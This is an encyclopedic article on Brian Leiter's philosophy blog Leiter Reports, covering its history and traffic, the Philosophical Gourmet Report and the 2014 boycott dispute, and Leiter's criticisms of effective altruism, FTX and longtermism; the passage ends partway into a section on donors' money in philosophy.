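# Leiter Reports on effective altruism, longtermism and artificial intelligence

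## The blog, its author and its influence in academic philosophy

Leiter Reports is a blog about philosophy and the academic profession that Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher at the University of Chicago, has run since 2003. It regularly covers appointments, department rankings, academic freedom and politics. Leiter has also posted, usually briefly, on effective altruism and the Oxford philosophers behind it, and on how artificial intelligence is affecting university teaching.

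Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and urges people to act on the findings. One of its early recommendations was earning to give, or taking a highly paid job to donate much of the income. Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher who taught for many years at Princeton, laid much of the groundwork by arguing that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve distant poverty. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income. Both men later argued for longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority.

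A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from a huge body of text and can write essays on request.

### The author

Leiter earned a law degree from the University of Michigan in 1987 and a doctorate in philosophy there in 1995, with a dissertation on Nietzsche's critique of morality. He taught at the University of Texas law school until 2008, then moved to the University of Chicago. He is a professor of jurisprudence there and directs the Center for Law, Philosophy and Human Values, which he founded.

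In legal philosophy, Leiter defends what he calls naturalized jurisprudence, the view that a philosopher who wants to know what law is should start from the concept of law used in the best empirical explanations of how judges decide cases. He also reads Nietzsche as a naturalist who explains people's moral beliefs by facts about their psychology. In 2025 he and Jaime Edwards published a book on Marx. Leiter describes his politics as left-wing, and his interest in Marx is useful background for his posts on philanthropy, where he looks for the causes of suffering in political and economic institutions.

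### What the blog carries

Leiter reported in *Blog Stats* (2004) that the blog's monthly visits rose from 4,941 in August 2003 to 66,867 the following April. For many years the blog was hosted on Typepad, a commercial service. When Typepad was due to close on 30 September 2025, Leiter asked readers for advice in *Blog service providers* (2025). Most of those who named a service recommended WordPress, largely because it could import Typepad posts, though one warned that the importer would drop images and files. Leiter moved the blog to WordPress. He already owned a domain name that matched the blog's title, so in *Please change your bookmark for this blog to* (2025) he told readers to bookmark that address, which led to the old site until the move and now leads to the new one.

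Leiter's selection from the last three months of 2021, *2021 in review, 4th quarter*, gives a fair idea of what the blog covers. Its 26 entries include a guide to studying philosophy in American law schools, the resignation of the philosopher Kathleen Stock from Sussex, a threat to tenure in Georgia and a complaint about right-wing newspapers that he numbered "part 373". Seven of the 26 are labelled "a discussion", meaning that Leiter raises a topic and readers discuss it in comments he moderates. One of the seven, from December, was already about artificial intelligence and had a dismissive title. Lassiter (2020), in *Leiter Reports year in review, 2nd quarter*, counted an average of 2.4 posts a day over one quarter, with "Phil in the News" as the most common tag.

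Most posts are short, and many are link posts, which point to or excerpt someone else's writing and add a few words of comment. A typical one is Leiter's *The peer academic reputation score* (2024), about a new ranking from the publisher U.S. News. He links to another blogger's table of the data, objects that Stanford does not deserve first place ("except maybe in California!"), and allows that for the top 20 or so the scores are less misleading than the overall ranking.

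Leiter sometimes quotes a passage only to disagree with it. In *My reply to Simon May* (2014), he reproduced a critic's sentences one after another and rejected each, so anyone who skimmed only the quotations would mistake the critic's views for his. An excerpt on the blog shows that Leiter thought the passage worth his readers' time, but if he adds no comment, it doesn't show whether he agrees.

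### Where the influence comes from

Much of the blog's standing comes from Leiter's ranking of philosophy departments. In 1989, while still a graduate student, he listed the 25 departments he thought best and called the list the Philosophical Gourmet Report. *The rise and fall of the philosophical gourmet report* (2014), on the intellectual historians' blog S-USIH, explained the name as a pun on the Gourman Report, an older guide to universities. The ranking went online in 1996 and became a survey. In *Philosophical Gourmet*, Healy (2002) compared analytic philosophers awaiting a new edition to "a bad child at Christmas", and thought Leiter's methods had improved with every survey.

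The Philosophical Gourmet Report's *Description of the Report* explains the current method. In October 2024 the editors invited about 550 philosophers to rate departments, and 239 (roughly 43 per cent) completed some or all of the survey. Each evaluator saw up to 89 lists of faculty members, with the university's name removed so that its reputation would not affect the score, and rated the overall quality of the faculty on each list. Evaluators were not allowed to rate their current employer or the university that awarded their doctorate. The editors deleted any ratings that broke this rule and averaged the rest.

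Hiding the university's name has limited effect, since a specialist can often recognise a department from its members. The selection of evaluators is a larger problem. About half of them had taken part before, and members of the advisory board nominated the other half. Critics call this snowball sampling, in which people already in a network choose who is asked next, so the results may reflect one circle of philosophers' opinion of itself. The editors concede that many evaluators are alumni of the top programmes, and say this is because they wanted to poll philosophers who are active in research.

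Departments still care about their rankings. The University of Leeds announced in *Leeds achieves top ranking in prestigious report* that it had come joint 33rd in the world and joint sixth in Britain, and its head of school called the placing "a stunning result".

The blog and the ranking support each other. Leiter posts the draft faculty lists before each survey, which gives departments a reason to read him. Between surveys he keeps a running record of who has moved, retired or died, most recently in *Lateral moves/retirements since the 2024 Philosophical Gourmet Report* (2026). The next survey is due in the autumn of 2027, and until then he publishes his own estimates. *PGR update, and some advice for prospective students* (2026) sorts 51 American programmes into four groups of rough equals, using the 2024 results, the moves since then and, "at the margins", each programme's job placement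 record. It advises applicants to choose within a group by interests and funding, and not to obsess over exact ranks. The advice is sensible, but the groups are Leiter's own judgement. The survey's rule against rating one's own employer does not apply to them, and Chicago, where he works, is in the second group.

Two smaller features, citation lists by field and polls, add to the traffic. Leiter's lists include *Philosophers working on free will & moral responsibility; and philosophers of science*. His polls are opt-in, so the respondents are not a random sample. Confucius finished 32nd in a poll on the great philosophers, just below Anselm, but this result is better evidence of the readers' views than of Confucius's importance. The same caution applies to a later poll on in-class writing.

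### How many people read it

Leiter bills the site as "the world's most popular philosophy blog", but no independent count establishes that. There is decent evidence of a large audience, at least in the past. TaxProf Blog's *Law Prof Blog Traffic Rankings* (2012) put it at 3.86 million visitors in the year to September 2012, about 10,500 a day, and fourth among the listed blogs edited by law professors. The list did not cover other philosophers' blogs.

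The closest thing to a direct comparison is Leiter's own *Alexa site rankings* (2020), which lists the positions that Alexa, a service that estimated web traffic, gave to several philosophy sites. Crooked Timber, a group blog with some philosophers among its contributors, ranked 197,362nd in the world, Leiter Reports 224,454th and Daily Nous, another philosophy news site, 529,875th. On those figures, the boast holds only if Crooked Timber does not count as a philosophy blog. Leiter doubted the figures because Daily Nous had dropped more than 160,000 places in 90 days. He gave his own traffic as over 10,000 visits a day, about the same as in 2012.

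No newer source settles the matter. Similarweb's *Top 10 dailynous.com Competitors* (2025) estimates 62,600 visits for October 2025, but that figure is for Leiter Reports' old Typepad address in the month after Typepad closed.

### The dispute of 2014

In *The revolt against Leiter* (Balkinization, September 2014), the law professor Brian Tamanaha ranked Leiter among the most influential people in both academic philosophy and legal academia. He wrote it because some 600 philosophers had just signed a protest against Leiter.

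The dispute began on 1 July, when Leiter attacked a ranking of departments by job placement that Carolyn Dicey Jennings, of the University of California, Merced, had been developing. Carrie Jenkins, of the University of British Columbia, then posted a set of resolutions about treating colleagues with respect, and wrote that she would not treat people who regularly fell short as "normal or representative" members of her profession. She named nobody, but Leiter took himself to be the target and sent her a derisive email. In September, Sally Haslanger of MIT and David Velleman of New York University published parts of that email and of others he had sent to Noelle McAfee of Emory, a critic of the ranking. The signatories of an open letter, soon known as the September Statement, then refused to work on the Gourmet Report while Leiter controlled it.

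Simon Cabulea May, a political philosopher at Florida State University who admired Leiter's work and valued the ranking, made the most careful case for signing. May, in *The September Statement*, argued roughly like this:

1. The ranking is close to official, and it exists only because philosophers cooperate with it.
2. Their cooperation gives its editor a standing that makes his attacks on colleagues more damaging, and fear of those attacks keeps people quiet about the profession.
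3. To let such conduct pass without any sanction is to tolerate it.
4. Ordinary philosophers have hardly any sanction available except to withdraw their cooperation, so they should withdraw it.

May thought the ranking's accuracy was irrelevant, since someone else could run it just as accurately. May also rejected the objection that most signatories would never have been invited to take part, because the purpose of signing was to show vulnerable members of the profession that others would stand up for them.

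Leiter replied in an update to *Cyber-smear campaigns and the future of the PGR* (2014). He wrote that people who take part in the survey show that they think the ranking is well run, but don't endorse his emails any more than they endorse his atheism. He regretted the email to Jenkins but denied that anything he had done was "abysmal and utterly unacceptable", as May had called it. On the question of fear, he replied that the internet was full of criticism of him.

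The comparison with atheism is weaker than it looks, because May complained that the ranking gave force to Leiter's attacks on colleagues, and nobody had suggested that it gave force to his atheism. The amount of criticism people published also cannot show how much they kept to themselves. Leiter partly conceded this, writing that the ranking might mute some critics and that neither he nor May knew whether it did.

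May had also pointed out that many of the recent targets were women, in a discipline with a poor climate for them. When an anonymous website made a similar charge, Leiter named eleven men he had criticised over the same period. That is a fair answer to a claim about whom he singles out, but May was worried about the effect on women and had expressly set aside any suggestion of misogyny.

Leiter also asked his readers whether he should produce the next edition. Of about 3,000 votes, 56 per cent were against. He blamed a social media campaign for the result, but because the poll was opt-in, nobody can say whether he was right.

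In *Philosophical Gourmet, PGR, Boycott, Carrie Jenkins*, a combative account, Leiter (2017) wrote that about 55 of the roughly 550 nominated evaluators had signed the boycott statement. If that is right, the boycott alone could not have stopped the survey. The pressure that mattered came from his own advisory board, a majority of whom asked him to hand over the ranking. According to Daily Nous' *Leiter Responds*, he called immediate departure "unacceptable" because he had already done much of the work on the 2014 edition.

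Justin Weinberg reported the compromise in Daily Nous' *Leiter to Step Down from PGR / The New Consensus* (2014). Leiter would edit that edition jointly with Berit Brogaard of the University of Miami, then leave the editorship to her and join the advisory board. Some critics thought the board seat left him too much influence. The philosophy department at Nottingham, in its *Departmental statement regarding the Philosophical Gourmet Report*, asked to be excluded from any edition that he edited or advised. Leiter later wrote that he had never intended to produce another edition.

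S-USIH wrote that autumn that the ranking was beginning to collapse, but it did not collapse. Kar and Pynes, professors at the University of Illinois and Western Illinois University respectively, now edit it. Leiter remains on the board as founding editor and was one of the 239 evaluators in 2024.

Leiter did lose his near-monopoly on the profession's news. Weinberg, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, had founded Daily Nous earlier in 2014, and by October one commenter there was already calling it a successful alternative to Leiter Reports. It is now the profession's other main news site. Weinberg welcomed the outcome of the dispute as a rejection of "abuses of power in philosophy", though he also thanked Leiter for years of work on the blog and the ranking. Daily Nous still refers prospective students to the Gourmet Report. *QS 2026 "World University Rankings" in Philosophy*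 (2026) lists it among the alternatives to a commercial ranking and notes that it has been criticised too.

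## Charity or political change: Leiter's objection to effective altruism

Leiter was friendly at first. In *Giving What We Can* (2010), he called the new pledge campaign "an admirable initiative" and sent readers to its website. His one doubt was that the same resources might do more good if people put them into "fundamental structural change in the political and economic systems of the wealthy West". He called this "a hard empirical question" and left it open.

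By 2015 he had an answer. Alexander Dietz, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, had written to him about an initiative for effective altruist philosophers. Leiter linked to it on 22 June in *Effective Altruist Philosophers* (2015) and said he was "a bit skeptical". His reason takes up part of one sentence:

1. Most human misery has systemic causes.
2. Charity never addresses those causes.
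3. Political change can address them.
4. So all money and effort should go towards systemic and political reform.

A systemic cause lies in political or economic institutions rather than in a lack of individual donations. Long before Leiter, Wollstonecraft, Kant, Marx and Mill all argued that almsgiving treats the symptoms of poverty and leaves its institutional causes alone. Leiter's version of this objection is unusual mainly in how much he concludes from it.

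### From "most" to "all"

Even if most misery has systemic causes, some doesn't, and if all money and effort went to reform, nothing would be left for people with, say, a rare genetic disease. More importantly, addressing the cause of a misery isn't always the best way to spend money on relieving it. Bad roads and lax policing cause many traffic injuries, but it doesn't follow that a city should close its ambulance service and hire more road engineers.

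Leiter's "all" can be defended for a single donor, but the defense depends on a comparison of results per dollar that he didn't offer. One donor's money is tiny compared with the world's problems, so if a dollar for political reform does more good than a dollar for anything else, she has no reason to split her giving. Many effective altruists already think about donations this way. The argument doesn't extend to everybody's money at once, because the best campaigns would run out of useful things to buy.

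The weakest word in Leiter's argument is "never". If he meant that charity does nothing for people whose misery has systemic causes, malaria nets are a counterexample. A donated net can save a child from dying of malaria even if the country's health service stays as bad as before. If he meant only that charity leaves institutions as they were, the claim is more plausible but is no longer an objection to donating nets. It is also still too strong, because donors have often paid for political change. For example, private subscriptions funded the British campaign against the slave trade.

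Dietz made a similar point, telling Leiter that the project "does not rule out donations in support of political change". Leiter reported this at the end of the post without comment. It is a good reply, because a philosopher who accepted Leiter's whole argument could still join the initiative and give everything to political campaigns. But it leaves open how much effective altruists actually gave to such campaigns.

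That political change *can* address systemic causes is true, but a donor also needs to know the odds and the cost. Here is an invented example. A donor has $1 million. A health charity would save one life for every $5,000, so 200 lives in all. A political campaign would spend the same $1 million on pushing for a reform that would save 10,000 lives if it won. The campaign breaks even with the charity when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

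*p* × 10,000 = 200, so *p* = 2%.

With a 5% chance of success, the campaign saves 500 lives on average and is clearly better than the charity, but with a 1% chance it saves 100 and is worse. So a donor can reasonably choose politics even when she will probably fail, which supports Leiter's objection. But *p* has to be the amount by which her own million raises the chance of success. If the reform had a 30% chance without her and has a 31% chance with her, her money has added only one percentage point, and she should have given it to the charity. If her campaign also carries a 1% risk of a backlash that costs 10,000 lives, she needs a 3% chance of success to match the charity. Nobody can estimate a real campaign's chances that precisely, so Leiter's description from 2010, "a hard empirical question", still seems right.

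### The Boston Review symposium

Leiter returned to the subject on 7 July in a two-sentence post, *Speaking of the pernicious influence of Peter Singer…*. He called effective altruism a "schtick" and "the latest form of self-congratulatory moral entertainment for bourgeois academics". A symposium in the magazine Boston Review had prompted the post. He thought it a shame that no Marxists had commented, but described the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton as "the voices of reason here". He didn't explain why, so readers have to look for the arguments in their essays.

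According to HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015), Singer had opened the symposium with the story of a former Princeton student who chose Wall Street over academia so that he could give more to the poor. Eleven people responded.

Acemoglu, who teaches at MIT, worried mainly about charity's effect on the state. When charities take over services that people expect from government, such as health care, citizens may find it harder to trust the government and have less reason to keep watch over it. He also doubted that anyone could measure the social value of a donated dollar precisely, because economic development does the most to lift people out of poverty and a given charity's effect on development is nearly impossible to work out. If political institutions drive growth, then a watchdog such as Amnesty may be essential, even though its results are hard to count. He also worried about earning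 to give, because a society that admires the trader who donates may come to think less of the community activist or the doctor in a war zone. But Acemoglu thought these objections would have little force while effective altruists remained a small group. He was warning about what might happen if the movement grew, and he did not claim that charity never helps.

Deaton, of Princeton, went further, arguing that development is "a political problem" and that the aid industry often makes the politics worse, because large flows of aid let rulers ignore what their people want. For example, he wrote that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, was "farming" Rwandan children, keeping more of them alive in exchange for support for his oppressive government. Deaton argued that randomised trials miss this kind of harm because they measure a programme's immediate effects and not its unintended consequences.

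Deaton's objection is stronger than Leiter's because it describes how aid could worsen the causes of misery, whereas Leiter claimed that charity does not address them. In the invented example, the donor would have to subtract that harm from the 200 lives the charity saves.

Agnes Binagwaho, then Rwanda's health minister, disputed the example in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* (2015), saying that all Rwandans had access to health insurance and that maternal mortality had fallen at unprecedented rates. Her reply doesn't refute Deaton, who had accepted that more children were living and was objecting to the political harm that came with it. But his evidence is about large flows of aid, mostly from governments, and it may not apply to a charity that hands out nets.

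Deaton tells students who want to relieve suffering to go to Washington or London. There they can oppose the arms trade, protectionist tariffs and trade deals that benefit only drug companies, and press for more research on tropical disease. These are reforms within capitalism, and neither of the economists Leiter praised called for the "fundamental structural change" he had wondered about in 2010.

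### Singer's answer and what it leaves out

Singer answered the political objection with the same expected-value calculation as in the invented example. He argued that effective altruists will work for a large reform if it has a higher expected value than more limited help. Where nobody knows the root causes of poverty, or nobody can change them, he thought treating the symptoms was the best that anyone could do. It still saves lives and preserves sight, which he called "not bad for Band-Aids." Deaton, one of Leiter's two voices of reason, had also already rejected "never". Singer pointed out that Deaton's book *The Great Escape* had called the case for aid against diseases such as smallpox "strong".

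Singer added that evidence for a better strategy cannot refute effective altruism, because effective altruists will then adopt that strategy. Ben Kuhn, who admired the critics' essays, named this move in *The Slippery Utilitarian*. The name is fair, because critics who say that effective altruists neglect politics are talking about what they do with their money, and saying that they would do something else if convinced does not answer that criticism.

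The philosopher Brian Berkey later published a more careful version of Singer's defence, against what he called the institutional critique. He argued, roughly, that if critics think institutional reform would do more good than direct aid, effective altruists already have a reason to support it. Critics who would put reform first even when it would do less good are asking for something hard to accept, since more people may die as a result. The argument works well against Leiter, who seems to think that reform would do more good, but it doesn't show that effective altruists have judged the odds of reform correctly.

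Deaton thinks they haven't. In an interview excerpted in *Julia Galef and Angus Deaton podcast discussion of RCT*, he recalled asking Singer why he never spoke about the arms trade and Singer replying, "Well, that's too hard." If Deaton remembered correctly, Singer was guessing that *p* is small, while Deaton guessed that it is large enough for lobbying to do more good than digging wells in the Sahel.

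Leiter named no campaign for donors to support. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024), complains that critics of the movement too often find fault "without offering a workable alternative". The article answers that critics owe no alternative if the movement does more harm than good. That answer doesn't cover Leiter's June 2015 argument, because he claimed only that charity fails to address causes, not that it does harm.

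Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, raises an objection that is harder for effective altruists to accommodate. Effective altruism grew out of consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best results. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Crary objects to the consequentialist idea that moral thinking should proceed from a detached "point of view of the universe". She argues that people recognise injustice through engaged, value-laden understanding, so a method that excludes it will undervalue collective political struggle. If she is right, effective altruists can't answer her by promising to support reform whenever it scores higher, because their method of scoring is flawed.

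Leiter's posts have nothing like this. He accepts the aim of reducing misery and disputes only the means, so Singer can agree with him in principle and continue as before. But his version has the advantage that readers can test it without first accepting a contested account of moral knowledge.

### "Moral entertainment"

Leiter's jibe about academics, that effective altruism is self-congratulatory entertainment, is a separate criticism. It concerns what the belief does for the people who hold it, and it could be true even if everything they believe about malaria nets is also true. He has been more careful about Singer personally. He wrote in *Peter Singer doesn't understand very much about Marx* (2018) that much of Singer's other work was "clearly worth reading, even for skeptics". In *Dembroff v. Singer* (2021), he condemned people on Twitter for repeating an anecdote that impugned Singer's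 character.

Leiter does have a theory of why motives matter. In *The Relevance of Motives, or the Hermeneutics of Suspicion* (2003), he posted part of a paper on Marx, Nietzsche and Freud, who attacked beliefs by exposing their real motives or origins. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur called this practice the hermeneutics of suspicion. Leiter defends it with an example in the style of the American philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief was justified and true, but it wasn't knowledge, because he was right by luck. Leiter concludes that a belief with the wrong kind of cause isn't knowledge, and that if class interest produced a belief, we have no reason to presume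 it is true. He adds that such a belief might still be true, and that we have reason to be suspicious of it, "nothing more".

Leiter's diagnosis of the example is doubtful. He says that the justification doesn't cause the belief, but Smith's evidence does cause his. The problem is that the evidence is unrelated to the fact that makes the belief true. The general idea, that a belief's origin affects its standing, doesn't depend on this example, and philosophers still argue about it. Roger White and Amia Srinivasan think that an origin can at most be a sign of something else that matters, such as disagreement among equally competent people. Leiter (2023), in *On the Relevance of Etiology to Justification*, argues against them that it bears directly on whether a belief is justified, though even if he is right, an unjustified belief can still be true.

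To use any of this against effective altruism, Leiter would have to show that academics believe in it because it flatters them, and his post gives no evidence of that. Flattery is unlikely to be why they believe in malaria nets, since randomised trials explain that belief well enough. The suspicion is more reasonable about the belief that a well-off person does her duty by giving away part of her salary and leaving the economic system alone, because well-off people would like that to be true. But giving costs money, and Singer mentions a couple who give away half their income. A professor who thinks that only political reform deserves support may also hold a comfortable belief, especially if he never donates to a campaign.

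The word "bourgeois" comes from Leiter's reading of Marx. About a month after the jibe, he posted the abstract of *Why Marxism Still Does Not Need Normative Theory* (2015), which defines "bourgeois practical philosophy" as philosophy that discusses what people ought to do without threatening capitalism. He says it addresses individuals, focuses mainly on what to believe, and is "obsessed with moral trivialities". Singer is one of the philosophers whose influence he traces. In 2022 he excerpted an essay from the socialist magazine Jacobin in *Peter Singer is the philosopher of the status quo* and called it "basically right". The essay criticises Singer for making each individual responsible for helping and not asking how people might act together to change the conditions that cause suffering. But Leiter doesn't use "bourgeois" to mean false, as Leiter (2025) described the philosopher Kwame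 Anthony Appiah's newspaper column as "mostly good bourgeois etiquette advice".

In Leiter's view, Marx had moral opinions but no normative theory, meaning a systematic attempt to justify those opinions, and he didn't need one. A revolution requires only people who are instrumentally rational, which means they take effective steps towards what they already want. Workers who can't meet their basic needs want to meet them, and no philosopher has to prove that they should. If political change happens this way, moral theory contributes little to it, and it makes sense to ask why universities produce so much moral theory. Leiter offers explanations he calls speculative, including the purge of Marxists in America and Germany and the expansion of universities. His reading of Marx is contested. Wills (2024), in *Karl Marx the Moral Philosopher*, argues that Marx meant his account of exploitation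 to explain injustice rather than set it aside.

This view fits awkwardly with Leiter's June 2015 argument about where money and effort should go. Instrumental rationality may give a badly paid worker a reason to want a different economy, but it gives a tenured professor one only if the professor already cares about other people's misery. So when Leiter addresses donors, his argument relies on the same concern for strangers as Singer's, even if he thinks that concern needs no theory to support it.

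In *How Are Ideologies False?*, Leiter (2024) explains more exactly when a morality deserves Marx's criticism. On his reading, an ideology contains false beliefs that favour the ruling class at the expense of most people's interests. For instance, a newscaster who calls the poor "unfortunate" implies that chance made them poor, when the cause may be other people's political and economic choices. A morality is ideological when people wrongly believe that it serves all classes alike. Whether they are wrong depends on how different economic systems affect people, which raises complicated questions that Leiter says he has not tried to answer. He also allows that a belief can serve someone's interests and be true. His example is Covid vaccines, which may have made money for drug companies and also greatly reduced deaths. Similarly, a donated net can flatter the donor and still protect the child.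 To show that effective altruism is an ideology in this sense, Leiter would need the evidence about charity and political reform that he left out in June 2015.

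## FTX, longtermism and donors' money in philosophy

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned a trading firm, Alameda Research. FTX lent customers' deposits to Alameda, which lost heavily in 2022. When customers rushed to withdraw their money that November, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. By early estimates, $8 billion to $10 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and money laundering a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. He has since lobbied President Trump for a pardon.

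Bankman-Fried was the most famous example of earning to give. According to an article excerpted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), as a student he told William MacAskill over lunch that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by earning to give.

By 2022 MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary lists some of the fund's commitments: $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which she calls MacAskill's main organisation; $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised; and about $7 million for fellowships, prizes and similar things at organisations he was affiliated with.

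People have drawn at least three conclusions from this: that the movement's ideas are false, that the ideas encouraged the fraud, and that the money compromised the philosophers. Each conclusion needs its own evidence, because a true idea can encourage a crime, and a donor can pay a philosopher to defend something the philosopher already believed for good reasons.

### The posts of November 2022

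Leiter's list of his own posts, *2022 in review, 4th quarter* (2022), includes one from November titled "'Effective [sic] Altruism,' Longtermism…and now the FTX crypto-currency disaster". Leiter used "[sic]", which marks an error in someone else's words, to mock the claim to be effective. He had made the same joke in *Philosophical ethics, "effective altruism," Bernard Williams, Oxford* (2016), where he recommended an essay partly for its funny remarks about the "effective [sic] altruist" Church. In the 2022 title, he mentions longtermism alongside the disaster but doesn't claim that one led to the other.

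In another post that month, Leiter asked whether it was "effective" altruism to give money to Republicans (Leiter Reports 2022). The full text was "SBF did, as well as to conservative Democrats." Leiter obviously expected readers to answer no. An effective altruist would want to know what the donations achieved, since a donor who cared most about preventing pandemics might support legislators of either party who would vote for preventive measures.

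The post also somewhat weakens Leiter's 2015 argument that all money should go to political reform. Bankman-Fried did give money to politics, but not to the kind Leiter likes. A donor who follows Leiter's advice still has to work out which politicians will reduce misery, and people disagree about that at least as much as about charities.

### Wenar, MacAskill and African life expectancy

Leiter gave a firmer verdict in 2024, after the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar published *The Deaths of Effective Altruism* in Wired, under a line proposing to put Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy on trial". In *Philosopher Leif Wenar on effective (i.e., short-term, measurable) altruism*, Leiter called the essay "a pretty wicked takedown, but basically right". He added that even the movement's emphasis on short-term measurable effects "involves bad measurements". Of the three conclusions people have drawn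 from FTX, Leiter's words here support only the first, that the ideas are false, and only in part. Bad measurements would show that effective altruists are wrong about which charities work, or how well, but not that it is a mistake to look for the charities that work best.

The passage Leiter excerpted is about MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. MacAskill answered sceptics who think there is "not much to show for" foreign aid by saying that life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa had risen from 36.7 years in 1950 to 56, "a gain of almost 50%" (actually about 53%). Wenar called this "pure hooey" and wrote that even aid's biggest boosters would cringe at the implication that aid had caused the whole increase.

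In the quoted sentences, MacAskill says only that donors spent "a tiny amount of aid" and that the welfare of the world's poorest people rose dramatically. Wenar acknowledges that a "tangle of qualifications" comes next, which the excerpt leaves out. But MacAskill was using the 19-year rise in life expectancy to answer people who think aid achieved little, and that works only if aid produced a fair part of the rise. The figure would be the same if aid had done nothing and economic growth and local health services had done everything. So Wenar is right that the figure is poor evidence, though he attributes a stronger claim to MacAskill than MacAskill makes in the quoted sentences.

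MacAskill could defend the weaker claim that aid accounted for just one of the 19 years, which would still be an enormous amount of good because hundreds of millions of people live in the region. To establish even that, he would need to compare what happened with what would have happened without aid. Researchers have made that comparison for malaria nets in randomised trials, so Wenar's criticism of the regional figure doesn't weaken the case for nets.

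Crooked Timber's *Wenar on why you shouldn't try to help poor people* (2024) picked out the same passage and questioned Wenar's logic.

The excerpt is also an odd illustration of Leiter's comment, because a change in a whole region's life expectancy over some sixty years is not a short-term effect, and nobody had measured how much of it was due to aid. In the post's title, Leiter describes effective altruism as "short-term, measurable" altruism, but nobody alive today will be able to measure whether longtermists succeed. Someone could accept everything Wenar says about measuring aid and remain a longtermist, so Leiter would need a separate argument against longtermism, which his comments on Wenar don't contain.

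Richard Pettigrew replied to Wenar on his own blog, in a post described on Crooked Timber as "rather sensible". According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Leif Wenar's Criticisms of Effective Altruism*, Pettigrew found it reasonable to ask charities to be more open about the unintended harm they do, and he examined Wenar's charge about accountability separately. That separation makes sense. Wenar opens his essay by suggesting that readers ask effective altruists how many people they have killed. Effective altruists can subtract any such deaths from the lives saved, but a more accurate count wouldn't settle the question of accountability, which is about who gets to decide and who answers for mistakes.

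### "This is amusing"

Leiter's other link post of 2024, *Fun with "tech bros" and neo-utilitarians*, excerpted an essay and commented only "This is amusing". The essay is evidently *Neo-Utilitarians Are Utter Philistines* by Justin Smith-Ruiu, a philosopher in Paris. Crooked Timber listed it with Wenar's as one of two "mighty takedowns" of effective altruism.

Smith-Ruiu makes fun of technology enthusiasts who think novels have too little information per page. His best example is Bankman-Fried's argument that Shakespeare is unlikely to be as good as people say, because the sixteenth century had too few people to have probably produced the greatest English writer. That's not an absurd first guess for someone who has never heard of Shakespeare, but readers have been comparing his plays with everything else for four centuries, and their judgment is much better evidence than the population of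 Tudor England. Anyone who believes in revising probabilities in the light of evidence ought to accept this. The story makes Bankman-Fried look foolish, but it doesn't show much about utilitarianism.

Smith-Ruiu's more serious accusation is about money. He writes that Bankman-Fried had a retinue of "philosopher-courtiers", and that financiers love to hear articulate people explain how to turn wealth into more status or a clearer conscience. Readers could reasonably guess that Leiter enjoyed this, but he didn't commit himself to its truth by using the word "amusing".

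### Did the ideas encourage the fraud?

MacAskill answered this charge within days of the collapse. In *A personal statement on FTX*, he wrote that if those involved had committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He said he had trusted Bankman-Fried and felt rage at him and self-hatred for falling for the deception.

The suspicion that the ideas played a part goes roughly like this:

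1. Earning to give supplies an unselfish reason to become as rich as possible.
2. A donor who wants to maximise the expected amount of good should accept risks that most people would refuse.
3. Someone who has accepted both may come to think that gambling with customers' deposits is justified, if the expected donations are large enough.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a donor can repeatedly bet everything on a coin flip, with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all. Each bet increases the donor's expected fortune by 2%. If every extra dollar does as much good as the last, the donor should keep betting. After ten bets, the expected fortune is about 22% larger, but the chance of having any money left is roughly one in 840 (0.51 to the tenth power).

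A small donor can fairly safely assume that every dollar does as much good as the last, but a billionaire who supplies much of a small field's funding can't. Good projects run out, and organisations that came to rely on the donor will have to close if the donor goes bankrupt. When the money at risk belongs to customers, their losses count too. So the third step doesn't follow even for someone who cares only about results. Effective altruists who also accept a moral rule against fraud have a second reason to reject it.

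This helps MacAskill, but his reply about what the principles permit doesn't address the suspicion about what they caused. A bank can forbid its staff to open fake accounts and still drive them to do it by setting impossible sales targets. Whether something similar happened at FTX depends on what Bankman-Fried was thinking, and many people have misused customers' money without any theory of altruism. Leiter may well suspect a connection, but he doesn't assert one in his 2022 title or in his comments on the two essays.

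### Who took the money

In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a discussion of MacAskill's book on longtermism, Schliesser (2022) asked longtermists to remember that their community "directly benefitted from fraud". He thought effective altruists' work outside longtermism was "mostly wonderful", and he left open how far "mutual backscratching" among the movement's intellectuals had made the fraud easier.

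Crary's figures make the benefit hard to deny, although committed money is not always paid. It is less clear whether the money compromised anyone. It can't be why MacAskill believed in earning to give, because he recommended that to Bankman-Fried before Bankman-Fried had a fortune. But MacAskill did have a conflict of interest, since he advised a fund that committed millions to organisations he was involved with, and this is a problem even if nobody's judgement changes. A rich donor may also pick out philosophers whose views suit him and make those views more prominent.

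Leiter's fullest discussion of that possibility is about a different donor, the John Templeton Foundation. The foundation, which had an endowment of $2.5 billion by 2013, pays for research on what it calls the "Big Questions", many of which touch on religion. Inside Higher Ed explained that this money matters so much to philosophers because they can go years without a grant, and a six-figure sum can transform a career.

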